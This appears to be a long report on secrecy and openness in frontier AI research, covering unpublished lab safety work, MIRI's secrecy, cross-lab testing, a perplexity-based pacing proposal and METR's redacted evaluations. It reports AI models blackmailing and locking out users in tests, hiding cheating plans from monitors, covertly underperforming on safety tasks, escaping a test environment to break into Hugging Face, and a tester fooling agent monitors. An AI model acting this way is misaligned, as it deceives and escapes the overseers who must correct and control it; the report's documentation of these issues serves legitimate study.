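Supporters of openness often point to China, where they say labs publish their methods and weights, other labs improve on them within months, and thousands of students and engineers learn from working versions of recent models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company lost little by publishing openly and that technical staff found it rewarding when others followed their work. He also thought a closed approach would protect a company only temporarily.

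The labs' own technical reports are better evidence that they build on each other's work than Liang's account, since he has an interest in describing his company this way. In 2024 DeepSeek published a design called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has processed, making the model cheaper to run. Moonshot used it in July 2025 in Kimi K2, whose architecture is closely based on DeepSeek's. Moonshot also trained K2 with a version of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that the American researcher Keller Jordan and others had published in late 2024. In February 2025 Moonshot described how to make Muon work for larger models, and the Chinese company Zhipu used Muon for its GLM-4.5 model that July.

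Although these companies compete, they saved each other some work. But American labs can read the same reports, and Muon began in the United States. Published methods help anyone who can use them, so they don't explain why China in particular would progress faster. An advantage specific to China would have to come from people, for example if engineers at open labs learn more or openness attracts better students.

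There is some evidence that China trains its own researchers well. In a 2025 study of about 200 DeepSeek authors, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that eight of the ten universities with the most papers in its data from leading AI conferences are Chinese. Its list of companies ranks Alibaba second and Tencent fourth, and the study suggests that both may be starting to focus on working with universities.

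None of this shows that openness is the reason. China also trains far more scientists. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering a year by 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Chinese labs can also improve quickly because they are catching up, in part through distillation if the American accusations are right. Separating these explanations would require comparing engineers with similar training at open Chinese labs and at secretive ones such as ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed.

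### Fast progress despite secrecy

The best argument that secrecy has done little harm is that AI has improved extremely quickly while the labs have become more secretive. In 2023, the benchmarks that separated the best models from the rest consisted of multiple-choice questions, school-level word problems and short pieces of code. By 2026, Cloutier and colleagues were comparing models on long software projects and research tasks. They found that the average time between major frontier releases had fallen from 213 days in the first period they studied, which began in 2022, to 51 days now. If secrecy were badly damaging research, one might expect at least some slowdown.

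Outsiders also benefit from research they can't read. Chesterman and Loy point out that free or cheap AI systems can help with programming and statistics at universities that never had much support for either. A biologist who uses a closed model to analyse data gains from the lab's secret methods without knowing what they are. This form of shared progress helps people who use AI more than people who want to improve it.

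Secrecy may also have funded some of the progress. Investors have put enormous sums into OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they expect the companies to stay ahead of their rivals. Open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). If the labs had published everything, they might have raised less money and run fewer experiments.

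But fast progress under secrecy doesn't show that more sharing wouldn't have made it faster, because the labs' resources also grew enormously over the same period. Allen and Taufer report that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, or growing roughly fivefold each year. If better methods also make training three times as efficient each year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in computing power. If more sharing would have raised the gain from methods to fourfold, the total would have been 20-fold. After three years, the more open field would be ahead by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. The fourfold figure is invented, but a loss of this size could easily go unnoticed when growth is this fast.

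The labs are also still using ideas from the open period, such as the Transformer and many of the methods for training models with human feedback. If secrecy reduces the number of such ideas, the effect might take years to appear. Secrecy has also been incomplete, because staff change jobs and Chinese labs publish methods, so the effect may be small so far. According to Mozilla's figures, the cost of running open models, which come from the part of the field that shares the most, has fallen six- to fiftyfold in three years.

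The investment argument is also uncertain. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI while giving away the weights of its best models. Its advertising income made this easier than it would have been for OpenAI, but the example shows that a company doesn't always need secrecy to justify a large research budget.

Researchers could study the question as Murray and colleagues did with mice, by looking at what happened when a lab suddenly released something valuable. DeepSeek's release of R1 is a good candidate. Researchers could count papers on training models to reason, see how many came from people new to the subject, and compare the change with subjects in which the best methods stayed secret. OpenAI's o1 had already made reasoning popular, which would complicate the comparison, but researchers could use papers begun in the four months between o1-preview and R1 to estimate roughly how much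 interest o1 had created alone.

Such a study would measure follow-up research but not the work that labs duplicate in secret. To measure that duplication, several labs could each give a trusted auditor a list of the training ideas they tested in, say, 2024. The auditor would match the lists and publish only the proportion of ideas that more than one lab had tried and how often the labs had reached opposite conclusions. In the three-lab example, about 31 of the 84 tested ideas would appear on more than one list. Nobody outside the labs knows whether the real proportion is closer to 5% or 80%.

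## Safety research that stays inside the labs

People who have worked at the frontier labs say that some safety research stays inside them. It would seem natural for a lab to publish its safety research and withhold its findings on capabilities, since a lab that thinks AI could be catastrophic should want its competitors' models to be safe too.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 LessWrong post by a researcher who writes as richbc, collects several accounts from current and former OpenAI staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer there, wrote that OpenAI doesn't publish most of its safety work and should do more to share it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Both could be right, because French-Owen saw more people working on practical problems such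 as hate speech than on existential risk. Gao added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he met pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk.

One Anthropic researcher told richbc in late 2023 that the company would publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things". These few accounts, some of them anonymous, are good evidence that labs keep some safety research to themselves, but they don't show how much they keep or how important it is.

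### Why a lab would hold back

Safety work probably goes unpublished most often because writing it up doesn't seem worth the time. A good paper takes weeks to write, and the lab needs the same people to work on its next model. Much safety engineering consists of small improvements to known methods, which may help a lot in total even if none seems worth a paper on its own. richbc thinks reasons like these explain most unpublished safety work.

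A lab may also worry about embarrassment. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told richbc that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Anthropic faced criticism in May 2025 after it reported in the Claude 4 system card that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes attempt blackmail in a fictional test scenario. It also reported that in other tests the model locked users out of systems or emailed the press and police about their wrongdoing. One commenter on richbc's post complained that news articles had punished Anthropic for its openness by vilifying Claude. Another thought the criticism was fair because Anthropic had presented the reporting of users as a feature, but in the system card Anthropic had listed it as one of several "concerning extremes". The next month Anthropic published blackmail tests of 16 models from several developers and found the same behaviour in its rivals'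 models. By testing competitors' models too, a lab can publish a problem without looking like the only company that has it.

Lawyers have reason to be cautious about publishing safety research, since a published finding can later help prove that a company knew about a danger. But hiding a danger can cost a company more than disclosing it. General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch for years before it recalled about 2.5 million cars. It paid compensation for 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited $900 million to the US government.

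Safety research can also have commercial value. Business customers want reliable models, so a lab that has found a way to stop its model from cheating on tasks may not want to share the method. richbc speculates that a lab might also save a finding until regulation makes safety more valuable, or hide a method that works but costs too much to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. There is better evidence from self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry in 2025 and found that they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which made their companies reluctant to share crash data.

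A commenter on richbc's post objected that this reasoning applies only to ordinary failures. A customer suffers directly if a model deletes the customer's files, but the risk of human extinction falls on everyone, so few customers would pay extra for a supplier that reduces it slightly. The commenter concluded that a lab loses little by publishing research that matters only for catastrophes. richbc replied that ordinary and catastrophic failures are hard to separate. For example, a model that secretly uses a company's computers for its own purposes would be a warning of worse failures and would also increase the company's computing bill.

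Labs also have a selfish reason to share. If one company's model causes a disaster, customers may lose trust in all AI companies and governments may restrict all of them. In the earlier game with two labs, a lab published if its recruitment benefit r was greater than c, its loss from helping a rival. For a safety finding, let h be what the lab gains when its rival's models become safer. It then publishes if

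r + h > c

Suppose an accident at the rival would cost the lab 40, and the finding reduces the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. Then h is 2. With a recruitment benefit of 1, the lab publishes if c is below 3. If the finding would also help the rival build a better product, c could easily be higher than that. (As before, the numbers are invented.)

### Research that does both

A lot of safety research helps build better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped make chatbots profitable. When OpenAI tested it on GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

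| Research | Use for safety | Use for capability |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | Text predictors become useful assistants |
| Scalable oversight, which helps people judge work too difficult for them to check alone | People catch mistakes and deception | Labs can train models on harder tasks |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations | Researchers may detect hidden goals | Developers may find inefficiencies to fix |
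| Preventing reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is marked | Models cheat less | Models do more of the work that customers want |

Another commenter on richbc's post thought that scalable oversight made up a large share of the labs' safety research, and that the labs wouldn't want to publish it by default because it was so useful for capabilities. This complicates any policy of publishing safety research but not capabilities research, because someone has to decide which label applies. A lab can take credit for a method as safety research, then call it capabilities research when a rival asks for it.

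A lab that thinks faster progress is dangerous also has a safety reason to withhold dual-use research. There are safety reasons to withhold working jailbreaks too, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A stranger worry is that future models will train on papers about AI misbehaviour and learn to behave that way. Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". He suggested filtering such papers out of the training data, and didn't think pessimists should stop sharing their opinions.

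### MIRI's policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, adopted secrecy for safety reasons in 2018, before any frontier lab had much to sell. It announced the policy in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes the passage on MIRI's results, which "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, usually because MIRI expected a specific safety benefit from the release.

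MIRI was trying to become less confused about how intelligent systems work in general, and it feared that a real insight might help people build them. It also hoped that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each idea was safe to share. In the short term, the secrecy policy doesn't seem to have stopped MIRI from growing. *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since late 2017 and said MIRI expected more.

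At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it their main focus. MIRI later made policy and communications its top priority. Secrecy may not have contributed to the failure, since much open research on the same problems has also progressed slowly. But outsiders had little chance to spot mistakes, and because MIRI has said little about what it tried, others could waste years on the same ideas.

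Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful partly because it would generate data on the consequences of such a policy. It has generated very little, and nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the policy kept a dangerous idea from spreading or whether there was no such idea.

### What outsiders lose

Independent safety researchers have to guess what the labs are doing. If they guess wrong, they may repeat work that a lab finished a year ago, which at least produces a public check on the lab's result. Or they may leave an obvious problem alone because they wrongly assume a lab is working on it. That mistake seems worse, and nobody may notice it for a long time.

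When a lab publishes a disappointing result, it can save outside researchers time. Many researchers had been studying sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking down a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the tool did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and that the team was making it a lower priority. Researchers elsewhere could disagree, but they could consider the result before working on the tool for another year.

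Outsiders also have to study weaker models or models they can't fully inspect. To test whether a monitor can catch a model planning to cheat, a researcher needs to see the model's reasoning, and the labs show users only a summary of it, or nothing. The researcher can use an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 instead, but a method that works on R1 might fail on a model that is better at hiding its intentions. Only the labs can check whether the method works on their own models, and they may not publish the results.

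It's hard to say how much safety research the labs hold back, because studies can count only published work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, slightly less than one per company per month. They found few or no papers on some subjects, including the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, and expected companies to have little incentive to study these subjects in future.

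*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them (12%) as work on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. They gave less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias, even though only the companies have detailed records of that use.

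Companies may be hiding research on the neglected subjects, or they may not be doing it, and neither study shows which. Finding out would require a list of each lab's finished safety projects, including unpublished ones. Even from a count by subject, without titles, outside researchers could see which problems the labs were ignoring.

### What rivals share

Labs share some safety information with each other, mostly when it reveals little about how they build their models and is more useful if competitors have it too.

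In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests. They published the results on 27 August.

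OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that on questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more things up. The Claude models were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

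One of OpenAI's tests also shows why a lab benefits from having a rival test its models. OpenAI wanted to see whether users could talk a model out of its developer's instructions, so it replayed conversations in which human testers had found weaknesses in particular models. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, but OpenAI had expected this because the testers had targeted its own models. A lab that writes all its own tests may miss weaknesses that its staff never think to look for.

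The safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models required fairly little trust. The models were already on sale, and OpenAI used the same public interface to Claude as any paying developer. Neither company had to show the other an internal model or a training method. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so some of the results were for models it was already replacing. The relationship also had clear limits. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI staff had broken the terms of service by using Claude's coding tools, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

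In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reading models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They argued that this kind of monitoring was valuable but fragile. OpenAI had found earlier that year that when it punished a model for writing down plans to cheat, the model learned to omit the plans and kept cheating. The paper asked developers to measure how well they could monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them before changing how they train their models.

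This warning works better if rivals hear it. A lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable may give up some performance, and it will be less willing to do so if its competitors don't. The labs also gave up little by publishing the paper, because it didn't reveal how they train models to reason.

The labs have a more permanent channel in the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. In March 2025, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, such as a model's ability to act on its own. From what the Forum has made public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for dealing with these capabilities, as richbc pointed out. It's unclear how binding the agreement is. A commenter asked how many full-time staff the Forum had, who they answered to and what its workshops had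 achieved, since some industry groups are powerful and others exist mainly for publicity.

Labs sometimes publish unflattering findings without any arrangement with a rival. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research tasks. Anthropic has published methods as well as warnings. In December 2022 it described Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. That paper could have helped any competitor build a better chatbot, so a lab will sometimes risk its commercial advantage. But the paper came out within weeks of ChatGPT, when Anthropic had no product on sale and much less business to lose.

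### The perplexity exchange

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published information that labs had treated as much more sensitive. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives a history of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. He proposed that developers use this measure to agree on common limits, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

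To calculate the measure, a lab shows the model text that it hasn't trained on and records the probability p that it gives to each correct next token. Over N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it assigned equal probability to eight possible tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

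Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded the proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

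Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve, "responding in kind", but argued that loss has three weaknesses as the basis for a limit.

One problem with a limit on loss is that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

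Kaplan also thought labs could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, a lab could add a meaningless token to the vocabulary and make the model always give it half the probability. This would halve the probability of every correct token, which doubles the perplexity. The lab could undo the change by ignoring the extra token. An auditor would catch this trick, but might miss subtler ones.

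A limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals. He suggests that labs also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Outsiders had raised some of the same problems, but had less information. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress by comparing open-weight models with similar perplexity. Their capabilities still improved about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, so a cap might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure this would hold for closed frontier models, but the labs could repeat the analysis on their own models in much more detail.

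The two companies' figures were informative even for people who disliked the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly. Nearly all the progress in between seems to have come from later stages of training, though part of the pattern could be a quirk of measurement. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last was well ahead of its best released model. Around the same time, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in their training run. Both companies had scored zero on computing power in the 2025 transparency index.

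Even so, the curves show a rival how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are improving, but not how. They also don't reliably show which of the two is ahead at pretraining, because the score depends on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens. For example, if one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another splits it into 80 with an average loss of 2.5, both have a total loss of 200, so they have predicted the passage equally well. But the first has a perplexity of 7.4 and the second 12.2.

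Both companies also wanted rules that would apply to their rivals. OpenAI argued that without shared rules, careful labs would fall behind, and said its pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reported. On the day of Altman and Brockman's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He said Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A lab that has slowed down, or is considering it, has good reason to publish figures if this might persuade others to slow down too.

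Secrecy would make such a limit harder to keep. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported the idea overall but warned that labs would keep discovering better training methods and stockpile them. If someone then stole the methods, or a lab abandoned the limit, progress could jump. They also thought auditors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets to check that no lab was gaming the measure, unless everyone relied on the companies' good faith. Neither company has publicly disclosed its algorithms or datasets in anything close to that detail.

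## What outside evaluators may see and publish

A lab can show outsiders what it won't publish. For example, an auditor checking whether a lab complies with a limit on AI training could read the lab's algorithms under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a verdict. Rivals would learn less than they would from a paper, and the public wouldn't have to take the lab's word for everything. But the public would have to trust the evaluator, especially if the lab controls how much of the evidence the evaluator can publish.

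### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, studied the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), came out that May.

METR began by sending the companies a questionnaire, and they supplied non-public details of what their models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.

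In the second phase, METR tested each company's most capable internal models. It could read the models' raw chains of thought, the written reasoning that labs usually hide from customers. It then wrote a private report for each company.

Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could reveal, and could redact or anonymise the rest. A company could also withdraw for any reason until it had approved something for publication, in which case METR wouldn't reveal that the company had taken part.

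METR wrote the public report and didn't need the companies' approval to publish it, though some of its earlier agreements had required a company's approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have begun operating without permission on a small scale, but couldn't have withstood a serious effort to stop them.

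Letting companies withdraw without being named probably made it easier to get four competitors to take part, but it could also bias the results. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious safety problem, and half of those 20 leave before publication. Then 10 of the remaining 90 have a problem, so the rate appears to be 11% instead of 20%. Readers of METR's report can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and left.

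They also can't see every redaction. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any notice in the text. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions but said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. A customer or regulator would learn little from the report about which of the four companies was the most careful.

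### Questions METR couldn't ask

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process for METR, described its limits in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious connection to misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. So the team had to work out the structure of its argument before seeing the evidence.

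METR could ask specific questions about dangers it already suspected. For example, it asked whether any model had an architecture that let it reason in internal numbers instead of English, and all four companies answered that theirs did not. But it could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". An evaluator limited to specific questions can confirm or dismiss a known worry, but is unlikely to find a problem that nobody outside the company has thought of.

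The answers passed through each company's lawyers and communications staff. Because the companies could still redact them, only a "tiny silo" within METR could discuss all the information for months. The team had already built its argument by the time METR could talk to a wider group, and METR's peers then raised many new considerations.

Cotra would prefer far more open research, but expects a system of outside audits to be the realistic option. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as they can instead of just a verdict. Labs learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry also need evidence to help set safety standards. And readers who see only a verdict can't tell a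 rigorous evaluator from one that a lab chose for being friendly.

Cotra's example of good practice was METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. METR didn't publish its prompts or code, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

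### The dispute over publication rights

Evaluators can learn more if they work inside a lab. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have detected the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A questionnaire probably would not have revealed this weakness.

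This kind of access is called embedded evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators a lot of freedom. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources said the labs worried that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The labs and evaluators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

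A lab can reasonably worry about its secrets leaking, since an embedded evaluator might learn as much as an employee and then visit a competitor. But restricting each evaluator to one lab would make it harder to compare labs, and there aren't many qualified people to divide between them. Having lab staff watch evaluators could also discourage employees from speaking frankly.

Reuters' sources said both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. In the companies' replies, relayed by Stan, Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve whole reports, and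 that evaluators could disclose any large cuts it made.

A lab can give evaluators editorial independence and still control most of the evidence. One person with experience of such reviews told Reuters that what evaluators need to know to judge a model's risk can overlap with what labs consider their most important intellectual property. An evaluator may then be allowed to publish the conclusion that a model is dangerous but not the reasons for it.

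### What Anthropic redacted

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members had company equipment and desks, and Anthropic could still require some redactions. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company couldn't veto METR's conclusions.

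METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

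Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR was allowed to reveal that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

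Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This case is difficult because safety is a reason both to publish and to redact. A chart showing which part of training is improving fastest would help outsiders judge whether AI research is getting out of control, but it would also show a competitor where to invest. Anthropic may well have been right about some of the redactions, but it also had a commercial interest in making them, and nobody independent could overrule it.

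One case that became public shows how a published report can leave out uncertainty. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, Brinsa writes. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

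The public sentence was defensible, but it made a close judgment look settled. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but they thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The terms of METR's reviews changed considerably over 2026.

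| Review | What METR saw | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, published in May | Internal models, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Redact its own information or leave unnamed |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, published in October | The internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any of it |
| Research speed at Anthropic, published in November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information |

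A company's formal rights over a review don't show how it will use them. Anthropic could have blocked the October review but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In November METR had more access and more freedom, and Anthropic removed much more. When an evaluator sees more secrets, the company has more to redact, so a heavily redacted report can still be more informative than an unredacted review of a document the company wrote itself.

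Anthropic also retained discretion over METR's access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny also reports that a member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

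Government evaluators can have the same problem. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models. It would have been Anthropic's second such refusal in a month.

### Models that stay inside the lab

Once a lab sells a model, customers can find faults in it, academics can test it, and the lab usually publishes a system card. None of this happens with an internal model. An evaluator's report may be the only outside account of such a model, so the evaluator's right to publish matters much more.

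This could become normal for the most capable models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer think the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The companies and other researchers have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use, and some insiders want to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

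The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't represent the views of thousands of employees. But some evidence about internal models is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were also unreleased.

Keeping a dangerous model inside a lab protects the public from people who would misuse it, but not from the model itself, and labs sometimes run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses for public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), suspected that the evaluations labs publish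 before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

Seeing internal models can also change outsiders' estimates of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that one of them was an unusual jump and that the overall pace hadn't changed. That explanation no longer fit the data once METR added the internal models to the chart. A policymaker who relied on public releases would have had an outdated estimate of the pace.

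METR designed its May report partly to address this problem. METR assessed companies instead of individual models and planned to repeat the process periodically, whether or not anyone released anything. But a company still has to agree to each review.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and voluntary promises

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how loosely a company can interpret a voluntary promise to disclose. In 2024 Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. Signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes were involved in testing them.

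Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also complained that the card had no substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK institute had tested the model.

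Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments, and confirmed that the institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. It had called the March version a "preview" and promised a fuller report with the final version. But the public could already use the preview, so people were already exposed to any risks it posed.

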